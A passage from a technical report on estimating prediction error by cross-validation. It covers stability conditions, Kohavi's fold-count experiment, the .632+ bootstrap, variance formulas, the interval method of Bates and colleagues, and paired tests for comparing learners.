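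They also assume stability, which means that removing one training case changes the prediction for a new case by a root-mean-square amount that shrinks faster than n^(−1/2). One-nearest-neighbour prediction narrowly fails this test. Removing a case changes the prediction only if that case was the new case's nearest neighbour, which has a probability of about 1/n. The prediction then switches to another noisy outcome, and the size of that change doesn't shrink as n grows. The mean squared change is therefore proportional to 1/n, and its square root to n^(−1/2). An appendix to the preprint lists this learner as stable, but only because of an error in which the 1/n probability is squared.

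One-nearest-neighbour also shows why an assumption like this is necessary. Its training error is zero if no two cases have the same features, so its interval contains only zero, however poor its predictions are. With q neighbours, the same calculation gives a change of about 1/√(qn), so the learner meets the stability condition as long as q grows with n. Using training error still requires q to grow faster than √n.

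The number of features must stay fixed too. In the preprint's test of ridge regression with 1,800 cases and 1,200 features, the intervals from training error and five-fold cross-validation never contained the true error in 100 repetitions. The leave-one-out interval contained it only 58% of the time, even though the leave-one-out estimate had an average bias close to zero.

The results also don't make training error suitable for choosing between models. Iyengar and colleagues point out that choosing by training error would always favor ridge regression with no penalty and the largest of several nested model classes. They add that analysts may prefer k-fold cross-validation when the stakes are high, because it tends to overstate the error instead of understating it.

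### Later work on the same question

*The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* suggests, as a minimal requirement, that cross-validation should estimate performance on unseen data at least as well as training error does. The nearest-neighbour results show that k-fold cross-validation can fail to meet this requirement. However, that paper and *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* both single out neural networks as models whose training error is especially optimistic.

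*A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (2025) studies the error of a particular fitted model, the same quantity estimated in the forest experiment. In its simulations, ordinary cross-validation estimated this error particularly well when the training set was larger than the test set, as it usually is in practice.

Other work supports leave-one-out. In *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent*, Patil et al. (2024) studied models fitted in many small steps. They proved, without assuming a linear relationship, that the leave-one-out estimate converges to the true error at every step.

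Unless there is a shortcut like the one for least squares, leave-one-out takes a lot of computing because the model must be refitted for each case. *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* (2026) tests an approximation for logistic regression, which predicts probabilities. On samples of 100 and 200 cases from the Pima dataset, the approximation took about a fifth of the computing time of ten-fold cross-validation. Its 95% intervals were slightly wider, with median widths of 0.191 and 0.122 for the two sample sizes, compared with 0.173 and 0.115 for cross-validation. Iyengar and colleagues say that such approximations are hard to extend to random forests.

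### When training error is good enough

The case against k-fold cross-validation is strongest for large datasets and learners that improve slowly with more data but give each training case little influence over its own prediction. Nearest-neighbour regression with hundreds of neighbours is the clearest example. For least squares with few features and tens of thousands of cases, training error and cross-validation are both adequate, and the only advantage of training error is that it saves computing time.

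For models whose predictions are weighted averages of the training outcomes, an analyst can check whether training error is usable by computing the average weight of a case's own outcome in its prediction. This weight should be well below about 1.2/√n, where n is the number of training cases. At that value, with normal noise, training error is on average too low by half the width of a 90% interval. With 10,000 cases, the threshold is 1.2%. Linear regression with 20 features is well below it at 0.2%, as is nearest-neighbour regression with 900 neighbours at 0.1%. In an ordinary random forest with fully grown trees, the weight is at least 63%, so training error is useless at any sample size.

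## Kohavi's 1995 experiment on the number of folds

In the least-squares example, going from ten folds to leave-one-out cut the bias of cross-validation from 3% to 0.3%. If bias were the only concern, an analyst with enough computing time would always use leave-one-out. The usual argument for stopping at ten folds is that leave-one-out has high variance. *Concentration inequalities of the cross-validation estimator for Empirical Risk Minimiser* (2010) describes this as a common expectation, and *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) still lists "potentially high variance" among the method's drawbacks.

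The use of ten folds dates back at least to 1984, when the developers of CART, a program for fitting decision trees, chose ten-fold cross-validation to decide how far to prune a tree. Most later comparisons used artificial or small datasets. In *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection*, a paper for the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI, Kohavi (1995) worked on a much larger scale and recommended ten folds. *A One-Sided Classification Toolkit with Applications in the Analysis of Spectroscopy Data* (2018) described ten as the most common choice and ten repeats of ten-fold cross-validation as standard procedure, citing a 2005 textbook.

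### Half a million runs

Kohavi ran two learners, C4.5 and Naive Bayes, more than half a million times in total. C4.5 builds a decision tree. Naive Bayes estimates how often each feature value occurs within each class and combines these frequencies as if the features were independent. Kohavi hoped that conclusions based on two such different learners would apply to others.

A public repository at the University of California, Irvine, had about 25 classification datasets with more than 500 cases. Kohavi chose six on which both learners kept improving past 100 training cases: breast cancer, chess, hypothyroid, mushroom, soybean and vehicle. He added a seventh dataset with 20 yes-or-no features and a random label, so no classifier can do better than 50% on it.

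To estimate a learner's true accuracy at a given sample size, Kohavi trained it on a random sample of that size, scored it on all the remaining cases, and averaged the scores over 500 such samples. He then tested each cross-validation and bootstrap scheme on 50 samples of the same size. The gap between the average of the 50 estimates and the estimated true accuracy showed the bias, and the spread of the estimates showed the variance. He chose sample sizes at which accuracy was still rising, because training on fewer cases causes little bias once the learner has stopped improving.

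### Bias, variance and stratification

Two-fold and five-fold cross-validation clearly underestimated accuracy. Most ten-fold estimates were reasonably good, and with 20 folds the bias was almost gone. In least squares, the bias also shrinks as the number of folds increases.

Variance was high with two folds for both learners. For C4.5, it was also high with leave-one-out and leave-two-out on three of the seven datasets. Kohavi concluded that 10 to 20 folds gave lower variance than leave-one-out but introduced some bias. He recommended stratified ten-fold cross-validation for choosing between models, even for analysts who had the computing power for more folds.

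Kohavi's evidence against leave-one-out comes from one learner on three datasets. With 50 runs, an estimated standard deviation has a standard error of about 10%, so the experiment could detect only fairly large differences between schemes. Kohavi also remarked that the variance hardly changed with the number of folds. He explained that if deleting a fold doesn't change any of the learner's predictions, the estimate is about as variable as a hold-out score on n test cases, however many folds are used.

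Kohavi's recommendation was for choosing a model, not for reporting its accuracy. A bias shared equally by all the candidates doesn't change which one is chosen. But the experiment measured the bias and variance of each learner's estimate separately, and didn't count how often each scheme picked the better learner. How often a scheme does so depends on the variance of the difference between two learners' estimates. The CART developers had already claimed that such differences are much more accurate than the estimates.

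The evidence for stratification was more consistent. Stratification raised the two-fold accuracy estimates, which were too low, by 7 percentage points on the soybean data and 2.8 on the vehicle data. With five folds, the gains were 1.1 and 1.9 points. Soybean has many classes, so an unstratified half of a small sample can easily contain too few cases of some of them. Stratification also reduced the variance slightly.

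### A majority rule and a memoriser

Kohavi also constructed a case in which leave-one-out fails completely. The learner ignores the measurements in the iris data and always predicts the most common species in its training set. The data contain 50 flowers from each of three species, so its accuracy should be 33.3%.

Leaving out one setosa leaves 49 setosas and 50 of each other species in the training data, so the rule predicts one of the other species and is wrong. The same happens for all 150 flowers, so the leave-one-out accuracy is 0%. Every fold has the same score, so the spread between folds is zero and the estimate looks perfectly precise.

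A random hold-out set has a milder version of the problem, because whichever species is most common in the training set is under-represented in the test set. When Kohavi held out a third of the flowers 500 times, the average accuracy was 21.68%. Stratified ten-fold cross-validation gives the right answer. Each training set has 45 flowers of each species and each test fold has five, so the rule classifies five of the 15 test flowers correctly however it breaks the tie.

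The iris data are unusual in having exactly balanced classes. Suppose instead that 100 cases have labels from independent coin flips. The chance of a 50/50 split is 8%, and the leave-one-out accuracy is then 0%. In all other samples, one label leads by at least two, so removing one case can't change the majority, and the estimate averages 54.3%. Leave-one-out is unbiased here because its overall average is exactly 50%, the true accuracy, but the occasional zero gives it a large variance.

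Kohavi's other example concerns the bootstrap, a family of methods that draw new samples from the existing data. A bootstrap sample is the kind on which each tree of an ordinary random forest trains: n draws with replacement, which include about 63.2% of the cases. The analyst fits a model to each sample and tests it on the cases left out. Because these models see fewer distinct cases, they tend to be less accurate than a model fitted to the full data. Efron (1983), in *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule*, proposed correcting for this by mixing in the training accuracy, which is too high:

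.632 estimate = 0.368 × training accuracy + 0.632 × accuracy on left-out cases

The .632 bootstrap overestimates accuracy for a classifier that memorises its training data, such as one-nearest-neighbour, when the labels are assigned by coin flip. The classifier scores 100% on its training data and about 50% on left-out cases, so the estimate is 0.368 × 100% + 0.632 × 50% = 68.4%, although the true accuracy is 50%.

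This also happened on real data. For C4.5 on the vehicle data, the .632 estimates were 9.8 percentage points too high, although they were almost unbiased for chess, hypothyroid and mushroom. The estimates varied little from sample to sample, so their spread did not reveal the error. *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods* (2020) gives the same warning about heavily overfitted clinical prediction models.

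### The .632+ repair

Kohavi's paper renewed Efron's interest in the problem. Efron and Tibshirani (1997), in *Improvements on Cross-Validation*, changed the fixed weights so that training error counts for less when the model overfits more. Their method uses three error rates. E₀ is the training error and E₁ is the bootstrap error on left-out cases. The third, γ, is the error the model would have if the features had no connection with the labels, which the analyst estimates by comparing every prediction with every label. Then

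R = (E₁ − E₀)/(γ − E₀)

w = 0.632/(1 − 0.368R)

.632+ estimate = (1 − w)E₀ + wE₁

R measures overfitting on a scale from 0 to 1. If there is no overfitting, R is 0, w is 0.632 and the formula is the same as before. For the memoriser on random labels, E₀ is 0 and both E₁ and γ are 0.5, so R and w are both 1 and the estimate is 0.5, which is correct.

In small samples, .632+ only partly corrects the bias of the .632 estimate. With one-nearest-neighbour, 20 cases and random labels, the true error was 50%, but the .632 estimate averaged 32.0% and the .632+ estimate 43.9%. The remaining bias arises because the method caps E₁ at γ, and the estimate of γ is never above 50% for this learner. The cap still helps on most datasets because it removes estimates worse than guessing.

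Efron and Tibshirani ran 24 simulation experiments with training sets of 14 to 100 cases. The learners were linear and quadratic discriminant analysis, nearest neighbours and classification trees. Five of the experiments used real data, including Kohavi's vehicle, breast cancer and soybean datasets. In each experiment, they divided the root-mean-square error of .632+ by that of leave-one-out cross-validation. The median ratio was 0.78 for estimates of the fitted model's error and 0.72 for estimates of the procedure's average error.

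They attribute most of the gain to smoothing. With a 0-or-1 loss, a small change in the training data can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Averaging over 50 bootstrap samples replaces each case's 0 or 1 with a fraction, which changes more gradually. They expected little difference for squared error, which is already smooth. Some of the gain comes from the cap on E₁, especially in the seven experiments with uninformative features.

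Leave-one-out is also not the strongest competitor. For one-nearest-neighbour, Efron and Tibshirani also ran five-fold cross-validation ten times with different splits, which takes 50 fits, the same number as their bootstrap. These are the root-mean-square errors, in percentage points:

| Experiment | Leave-one-out | One five-fold run | Ten five-fold runs | .632+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cases, 5 features | 15.1 | 15.5 | 13.3 | 12.0 |
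| 14 cases, random labels | 16.8 | 16.3 | 13.8 | 12.8 |
| 20 cases, 2 features | 12.3 | 13.4 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| 20 cases, random labels | 13.6 | 13.9 | 11.7 | 9.2 |

A single run of five-fold cross-validation is about as accurate as leave-one-out. Ten runs give roughly half the improvement that .632+ does, without a correction formula that can fail.

### An exact formula for the variance

In *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, O'Connell and Speiser (2026) show why the standard explanation for the high variance of leave-one-out is misleading. According to that explanation, the training sets are nearly identical, so the errors rise and fall together and averaging them does little to reduce the variance. O'Connell and Speiser start from the fact that each case affects the estimate in two ways, through its own loss when it is left out and through the models it helps to train.

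A scheme gives each case a validation weight vᵢ, its share of all the test evaluations, and a training weight wᵢ, its share of all the training. Each set of weights adds up to 1. If all training sets have the same size, the variance for a given set of splits is exactly

σ_V² Σvᵢ² + σ_T² Σwᵢ² + 2γ₀ Σvᵢwᵢ + (joint effects)

Here σ_V² is the variance across cases of the expected loss on a case when it is left out. σ_T² is the variance in how much a training case changes the fitted model's true error, multiplied by the size of the training set. γ₀ is the covariance between these two influences. The joint effects cover everything that depends on particular combinations of cases, and they can't be negative.

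In k-fold cross-validation, every case is tested once and trained on k − 1 times, so every weight is 1/n. Each of the three sums is then 1/n, whatever the value of k, and the variance is

(σ_V² + σ_T² + 2γ₀)/n + (joint effects)

Equal weights also minimize the first part for a given training size, which is what O'Connell and Speiser mean by calling k-fold variance-optimal at first order. The overlap between training sets makes the errors correlated, but the correlations add the same total, (σ_T² + 2γ₀)/n, for any number of folds. The three constants can depend on the size of the training set, but for most learners they stabilize as it grows.

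Random-split cross-validation weights cases unequally because some are tested more often than others. With ten random splits that each hold out 10% of the data, about 35% of the cases are never tested. When the training terms are negligible, the first-order variance is 1.9 times that of ten-fold cross-validation for the same number of fits. These terms are negligible in large samples when the learner minimises the same smooth loss used to score it.

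To compare fold counts more finely, O'Connell and Speiser divide the variance in another way. Sampling variance comes from the choice of dataset and depends only on the size of the training sets. Split noise comes from the random assignment of cases to folds. With R independent repeats,

variance = sampling variance + (split noise of one run)/R

Leave-one-out has no noise from the random choice of folds, so if sampling variance doesn't rise with the size of the training set, no k-fold scheme has a lower variance. In a simulation with 250 cases of a kernel smoother, which predicts from a weighted average of nearby cases, the variance fell at each step from two-fold to five-fold, ten-fold and leave-one-out. This held for squared error on both numerical outcomes and predicted probabilities.

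They think the condition on sampling variance usually holds, but they give exceptions. One is a rule that estimates a probability by averaging the observed frequency with a fixed guess of 0.75. If the true probability is between 5/12 and 1/2, the sampling variance rises with more training data.

One-nearest-neighbour seems to be another exception. In the experiment with 20 cases and two features, the five-fold estimate had a standard deviation of 14.4 percentage points for a single run and 12.2 for the average of ten runs. By the formula above, unlimited repeats would reduce this to about 11.9. Leave-one-out had a standard deviation of 13.3, so its sampling variance was higher even though it trained on 19 cases instead of 16. The other three experiments in the table show the same pattern. Removing one case can completely change a nearest-neighbour prediction, and a decision tree can be just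 as sensitive, which may be why Kohavi found high leave-one-out variance for C4.5 but not for naive Bayes.

### Learners that favour few folds or many

Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, that more folds make the estimate less accurate in the worst case. They studied empirical risk minimisers, which are learners that choose whichever rule makes the fewest errors on the training data. For any such learner, they proved that there is a population on which the mean squared error of k-fold cross-validation on n cases is at least of order √k/n. A separate test set of n cases would have an error of order 1/n.

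Their proof uses the majority rule on coin-flip labels. If every case has the same features, a learner that minimises training error must predict the more common label. The true error is always 50%, so any error in the estimate is due to variance. The right-hand column below shows the results of their exact formula for this rule, for 100 cases. The middle column is for the rule that always predicts the training mean, applied to normally distributed outcomes with a variance of 1. For that rule, the variance of the estimate is (2/n²)(n − k + k⁴/(k − 1)³).

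| Scheme | Standard deviation, mean rule | Standard deviation, majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.151 | 6.4 points |
| 5-fold | 0.145 | 7.0 points |
| 10-fold | 0.144 | 7.8 points |
| Leave-one-out | 0.144 | 15.0 points |

More folds reduce the variance for the mean rule, though the difference is tiny beyond five folds. For the majority rule, leave-one-out is nearly twice as variable as ten-fold, and its estimate from 100 cases is about as noisy as a score on a separate test set of 11 cases.

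Both results are correct, but they rest on different assumptions. The first-order result of O'Connell and Speiser requires the joint effects to be small compared with 1/n. For the majority rule on fair coin flips, the joint effects account for essentially all of the variance. The other cases are about equally likely to favour either label, so a case's expected loss is 50% whichever label it has, and σ_V² is practically zero. No training case can change the rule's true error either, so σ_T² is zero. The variance comes mainly from whether the labels happen to be nearly tied, which depends on all of them together. The exact formula still holds, but its first three terms give no useful information about the number of folds.

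The worst case is also specific to one population, in which both labels are equally likely. If 400 labels are set by fair coin flips, there is a 4% chance of an exact tie, which makes the leave-one-out accuracy zero. If one label has a probability of 60%, the chance of a tie falls to about 1 in 88,000. A lower bound for the worst population therefore doesn't show what happens on a typical one. A theorem about well-behaved learners doesn't cover other learners, which may still behave badly.

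Nachum and colleagues also give an example that favours many folds. The learner has to identify a linear function with d unknown coefficients, using arithmetic in which numbers wrap around to 0 on reaching a prime q. With at least d independent training cases, it finds the function exactly and makes no errors. With fewer, it picks at random among the functions that fit, and nearly always picks the wrong one. Suppose d is 95, q is 11 and there are 100 cases. A model trained on all 100 almost certainly makes no errors. Ten-fold cross-validation trains on only 90 cases and gives an error estimate of about 91%, while leave-one-out trains on 99 and its estimate is almost always correct.

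They explain the two examples by splitting the mean squared error into parts. One main part measures how far the average true error of the k models is from that of the final model. The other is the covariance between the error estimates from different folds. The first part causes the problem for the linear learner, and the second causes it for the majority rule. No single k is best for both, and they conclude that no number of folds is optimal in every case.

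For some learners, cross-validation is hardly better than testing on a single fold. Nachum and colleagues constructed a rule that switches its prediction back and forth as the number of positive labels in the training data rises. The error of its cross-validation estimate is of order k/n, the same order as with a single fold.

### Choosing k, repeating and computing cost

Ten folds remain a sensible default, but leave-one-out does not always have a high variance. For learners whose predictions change little when one case is removed, the variance is almost the same with either method, so the choice depends on bias and computing time. More folds are worthwhile if the learner is still improving quickly with more data. Where leave-one-out can be computed with a shortcut, as in least squares, it is both faster and less biased than ten folds.

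Repeated five-fold or ten-fold cross-validation is safer for single decision trees, one-nearest-neighbour and other unstable classifiers. Stratification makes sense for any classification problem with independent cases, because it requires no extra model fits and prevents failures like the one on the iris data.

Repeating the splits reduces only the split noise. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) recommends it for small samples, where the division into folds can matter a lot. Ten repeats remove 90% of the split noise, so more are seldom worthwhile. If the estimates from the first few repeats are nearly identical, further repeats won't help. Close agreement doesn't mean that the estimate is accurate, because all the repeats use the same dataset. Measuring the full variance from one dataset is much harder. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004)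 proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no estimator of that variance is unbiased for every population.

The advice is different for the AUC, a common score for yes-or-no predictions. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. When the analyst computes it separately in each fold, only positive-negative pairs within the same fold count. With ten folds, that is a tenth of all the pairs, and adding folds reduces the share further. In O'Connell and Speiser's simulations, five-fold estimates of the AUC had lower variance than ten-fold ones at every sample size. The analyst can instead divide the positive and negative cases into k folds each and hold out every combination of one positive and one negative fold. This covers every pair but takes k² fits.

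If fitting time is proportional to the number of cases, k-fold cross-validation takes as long as k − 1 fits to the full dataset. That is 4 fits for five folds, 9 for ten folds, 90 for ten repeats of ten-fold, and 999 for leave-one-out on 1,000 cases. O'Connell and Speiser show that, under somewhat stronger conditions, one run with many folds has a lower variance than several runs with fewer folds and the same total number of fits. The gain can be very small. For the mean rule with 100 cases, the standard deviation of one 50-fold run is about 0.1% lower than that of five ten-fold runs. For one-nearest-neighbour, ten five-fold runs were more accurate than leave-one-out in all four experiments, but they also took more fits because there were so few cases.

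## Confidence intervals for cross-validated error in a simulated study

The usual confidence interval for a cross-validated error can be much too narrow. Bates and colleagues show this with simulated datasets of 90 cases and 1,000 features. Only four of the features affect the yes-or-no outcome, and even a model with the true coefficients would misclassify 20% of new cases. Bates and colleagues fit a sparse logistic regression, which uses a penalty to set most coefficients to zero. They fixed the strength of the penalty in advance, so tuning does not affect the result.

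The simulation covered 1,000 datasets. For each one, a 90% interval was computed from ten-fold cross-validation and compared with the true error of the fitted model. The intervals should have missed the true error 10% of the time but missed it 31% of the time. They would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to bring the miss rate down to 10%.

Bias in the cross-validation estimate explains little of how often the intervals miss the true error. In a nearly identical simulation, the estimate averaged 41.8% and the true error averaged 41.3%. The interval was entirely above the true error in 16% of the datasets and entirely below it in 12%.

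### Why the intervals are too narrow

Write eᵢ for the loss on case i when it is left out, and ē for the average of the n losses. The usual standard error, which Bates and colleagues call naive, is

SE = √[ Σᵢ (eᵢ − ē)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

and the 90% interval is ē ± 1.645 × SE. This recipe treats the losses as independent. But losses in the same fold come from the same model, so if that model is poor, they all tend to be high. Losses in different folds are linked too, partly because each case helps to train the model that predicts the other.

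Let V be the variance of a single loss, C₁ the covariance of two losses in the same fold and C₂ the covariance of two losses in different folds. With m cases per fold, the true variance of the estimate is

Var(ē) = [ V + (m − 1)C₁ + (n − m)C₂ ] / n

With n = 90 cases and ten folds, each loss shares a fold with 8 others, and the remaining 81 are in other folds. If V is the variance of a single loss and C is the average covariance over all pairs of losses, the true variance of the mean loss is (V + (n − 1)C)/n. The square of the naive standard error has expected value (V − C)/n, which is the true variance minus C.

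Even a very small C can make the naive standard error too small, because 90 losses form 4,005 pairs. If the average correlation between two losses is 1.7%, the true standard error is 1.6 times the naive one. In terms of O'Connell and Speiser's variance formula, the naive standard error mostly captures the effect of each case's own loss and leaves out the case's effect on the models it helps to train.

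One run of cross-validation doesn't contain enough information to estimate the covariances and add them in. Let μ be the expected loss. The squares of the losses average V + μ², the products of two losses in the same fold average C₁ + μ², and the products across folds average C₂ + μ². That gives three averages for four unknowns. The weights that combine V, C₁ and C₂ into Var(ē) add up to one, so applying them to the three averages gives Var(ē) + μ², and nothing in the run can remove the μ². Bengio and Grandvalet's impossibility theorem shows that no other formula can estimate Var(ē) without bias from a single run.

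Their theorem leaves two ways forward. An analyst can fit more models than a single run provides, or can assume something about the learner.

### The interval method of Bates et al.

Bates and colleagues fit more models. They call their procedure nested cross-validation, but that name usually refers to a way of tuning a model's settings, so "the interval method of Bates et al." is a less confusing name.

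The method rests on an identity about hold-out data. Set part of the data aside and run cross-validation on the rest, which gives an error estimate A. Then fit one model to all of the rest. Let T be the true error of that model and H its average loss on the cases set aside. The identity is

E[(A − T)²] = E[(A − H)²] − E[(H − T)²]

The left-hand side is the mean squared error of cross-validation. It can't be observed directly because T is unknown, but both terms on the right can be estimated. The first can be estimated from A and H alone. The second is the variance of a hold-out average, and the standard formula is valid because the losses come from one fixed model on independent cases. The identity holds because the cases set aside did not affect A or T. For any given training data, H equals T plus noise with mean zero, so on average the squared gap between A and H exceeds the squared gap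 between A and T by the variance of that noise.

With ten folds, the steps are:

1. Set one fold aside. Run nine-fold cross-validation on the other nine folds, so that each model trains on eight of them. The average loss is A.
2. Fit a model to all nine folds and score it on the fold set aside. The average loss is H.
3. Record (A − H)². Also record the variance of the losses in the fold set aside, divided by the number of cases in it.
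4. Repeat this with each fold set aside in turn, and then with many new random divisions into folds. Bates and colleagues used 200, because fewer gave unstable results.
5. Average each of the two recorded quantities and subtract the second average from the first. This estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation on nine tenths of the data. Multiply it by 0.9 to adjust for the full dataset.
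6. Take the square root and use it in place of the naive standard error. If it is smaller than the naive standard error, or more than √10 times as large, replace it with the nearer of those two limits.
7. Centre the interval on the average of all the A values, after correcting for bias.

The bias correction is needed because the models behind A train on only 80% of the data. It assumes that the procedure's error has the form a + b/n, so with ten folds it equals 1.8 times the gap between the average A and the ordinary ten-fold estimate. The correction works well in the earlier least-squares example, which has 100 cases and 20 features. The expected error there is 1.339 with 80 training cases and 1.290 with 90, so the corrected figure is 1.339 − 1.8 × 0.049 = 1.251, compared with a true value of 1.253.

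The next table shows how often nominal 90% intervals missed the error of the fitted model. The single-split method trains the model on 80% of the data, tests it on the other 20% and then refits it on all the data. The last column gives the width of the Bates et al. intervals as a multiple of the usual width.

| Data | Cases | Usual interval | Bates et al. | Single split | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
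| Simulated yes/no outcome, 20 features | 100 | 18% | 8% | 13% | 1.23 |
| Simulated yes/no outcome, 1,000 features | 90 | 28% | 13% | 16% | 1.53 |
| Simulated yes/no outcome, 1,000 features | 200 | 21% | 8% | 13% | 1.66 |
| Simulated numerical outcome, 500 features | 100 | 27% | 5% | 15% | 1.89 |
| Crime rates of US communities, 99 features | 50 | 24% | 14% | 34% | 2.82 |
| Crime rates of US communities, 99 features | 100 | 17% | 9% | 25% | 1.46 |
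| Corn or oats from radar images, 174 features | 50 | 14% | 8% | 35% | 1.21 |

The new intervals' coverage is much closer to the target in every case, though it doesn't always match it. With 50 communities, the true error was above the interval in 13% of samples and below it in 1%. This is probably because a few communities with very large errors contribute much of the average loss, so a small sample without them gives both a low estimate and a low standard error.

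A single split is a poor alternative in samples this small. Its intervals were about twice as wide as the usual cross-validation intervals and still missed the true error too often. With 50 cases, the test set has ten, which is too few for an interval based on the normal distribution. Refitting the model on all the data also makes the interval slightly too narrow in theory, because the test set doesn't measure how the refitted model's error varies, but Bates and colleagues don't consider this a practical concern.

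The main drawback of their method is the amount of computation it needs. Each division into ten folds requires training ten models with one fold left out and 45 with two left out. For 200 divisions, that makes 11,000 fits, compared with ten for ordinary cross-validation. On the simulated data with 90 cases, the computing time rose from 0.16 seconds to 6.3 seconds, which hardly matters. But for a model that takes an hour to fit, 11,000 fits would take 15 months on one machine.

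The extra work is most worthwhile when cases are scarce relative to features. In least squares with 20 features, the usual intervals had poor coverage with fewer than about 400 cases. With ten cases per feature, they missed the true error about 15% of the time. Changing the number of folds made little difference. Bates and colleagues expect the usual intervals to do better with stronger regularisation (a heavier penalty on complicated models), but they have no exact rule for when those intervals are safe.

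### The fitted model and the average model

The miss rates in the table are for Err_XY, the error of the fitted model, because the hold-out identity uses that quantity. For least squares, though, cross-validation estimates the average error of the procedure, Err, more closely than it estimates Err_XY. The proof assumes that the linear model is correct and that the noise is normal with constant variance.

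Adding any linear function of the features to all the outcomes shifts the weights of every model fitted during cross-validation by that function's coefficients, so the left-out errors and the cross-validation estimate don't change. Subtracting the linear function fitted to the full dataset leaves only the residuals of that fit, so the estimate depends on the outcomes only through those residuals. As with leave-one-out, the residuals are independent of the fitted weights for given features, so the estimate is independent of the fitted model's true error.

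Differences in the features have little effect on the fitted model's error. With 100 cases, 20 normal features and a noise variance of 1, the formulas in the appendix of Bates and colleagues imply that this error has an average of 1.253 and a standard deviation of 0.091. Differences in the noise contribute 0.090 to the standard deviation and differences in the features contribute 0.010 (their squares add). The rescaled training error has a root-mean-square error of 0.198 as an estimate of the procedure's average error and 0.218 as an estimate of the fitted model's error, so it can be used to estimate both. But because it is also independent of the fitted weights, a low estimate is no evidence that the fitted model's error is below average.

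The same independence holds for Mallows' Cp, the bootstrap estimates and a hold-out score followed by refitting. It weakens for other learners. The correlation between the estimate and the fitted model's error was small in logistic regression, though higher than in least squares, and reached about 15% in ridge regression with a strong penalty. As the dataset grows with a fixed number of features, the two errors become so similar that the choice between them no longer matters.

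The expected cross-validation estimate is typically larger than the average error of the procedure, as the published article's results and appendix show. Section 3.3 of the article mistakenly describes it as typically smaller.

### Intervals justified in large samples

*Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (Bayle, Janson and colleagues, 2020) instead makes assumptions about the learner. It also uses a third target, the k-fold test error, which is the average true error of the k models that cross-validation fits. The paper proves a central limit theorem for this target. As the sample size n grows, the gap between the cross-validation estimate and the k-fold test error, multiplied by √n, approaches a normal distribution whose variance the analyst can estimate.

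The main condition is a form of stability. Replacing one training case changes both the model's loss on a new case and its average loss. The mean square of the difference between these two changes must shrink faster than 1/n, or faster still if the losses become less variable as n grows. For a fixed number of folds, a weaker condition is enough.

One of their variance estimates is the square of the naive standard error multiplied by (n − 1)/n, so their interval is practically the same as the one that missed 31% of the time. The theorem is still correct because its target is the k-fold test error, which varies with the k models that happen to be fitted. Subtracting each model's true error from its losses leaves remainders that are independent within a fold once the model is fixed, so their covariance is exactly zero. Between folds, the covariance is negligible if the learner is stable. An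 interval for Err or Err_XY must also account for the variation in the true errors that were subtracted, which this interval leaves out.

Bates and colleagues attribute the poor coverage in their simulations partly to a large-sample theorem that concerns the k-fold test error rather than the error of the fitted model, and partly to samples too small for the theorem to be a good guide. In their least-squares example, the cross-validation estimate had a correlation of 8.5% with the k-fold test error, but less than 1% with the error of the fitted model.

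Bayle and colleagues tested 95% intervals on particle-physics data and flight delays, with between 700 and 11,000 training cases. The learners were random forests, neural networks, and penalised logistic and ridge regression, with settings chosen to make them stable. Coverage was close to 95% even with 700 cases, and the intervals were narrower than those from the popular alternatives. Intervals based on inequalities that hold at every sample size are too wide to be useful. For ridge regression, the narrowest of these was 91 times as wide as the widest interval from the central limit theorem.

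The usual interval is therefore reasonable for a well-regularised learner with thousands of cases. It is risky with 100 cases and hundreds of features, because the stability condition or the large-sample approximation may not hold.

Lei notes that central limit theorems for cross-validation can be centred either on the average error of the k fitted models or on its expected value, which is the procedure's average error at the reduced training size. Austern and Zhou's *Asymptotics of Cross-Validation* (2020) takes the second approach, which requires stronger stability conditions, including one on how the effects of replacing two training cases interact. The paper's standard error comes from repeated leave-one-out runs on datasets of half the original size, which take too much computing for most learners. When Bates and colleagues tried it on least squares with 20 features and 200 cases, the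 intervals were about twice as wide as those from their own method, which already had correct coverage. The excess width had largely gone by 800 cases.

*Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) benchmarked a wide range of interval methods. Such comparisons take a lot of computation because measuring coverage means repeating each method on many datasets, and this one used two supercomputing systems. The quotation marks around "the" are appropriate because this report has used "generalization error" for three different errors.

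### Tests for comparing two models

An analyst choosing between two learners can subtract the second learner's loss from the first's on each left-out case. The average difference estimates how much better one learner is. This is often easier to estimate than either learner's error, because a case that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, and the subtraction cancels the shared part of the loss.

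Suppose two classifiers each get 20% of 1,000 cases wrong, and on 4% of the cases one is right and the other is wrong. If we ignore the dependence between folds, each error rate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, the difference between the error rates would have a standard error of 1.8 points. The standard error calculated from the paired losses is only 0.6 points.

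The traditional tests ignore the dependence. One common version draws J random splits, computes the difference in test error on each, and applies a t-test as if the J differences were independent. The estimated variance of their average is s²/J, where s² is the variance of the differences between splits. An analyst could make almost any difference look significant by drawing more splits. A correction proposed by Nadeau and Bengio in 2003 replaces the variance with

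s² × (1/J + n₂/n₁)

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the training and test sets. With 90/10 splits, the correction makes the standard error 1.45 times as large for ten splits and 3.5 times as large for 100. It is a rule of thumb, because the added term depends only on the sizes of the two sets and the real covariance depends on the learner as well. In the experiments of Bayle and colleagues, intervals from the uncorrected version had clearly too little coverage, while the corrected ones came close to 95%.

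Their own test applies the central limit theorem to the differences in loss. At the 5% level, the first learner counts as better if the average difference is more than 1.645 standard errors below zero. With stable learners, the test gave false positives less than 5% of the time and detected real differences more often than the alternatives. A test on a single hold-out set was also valid but much less powerful.

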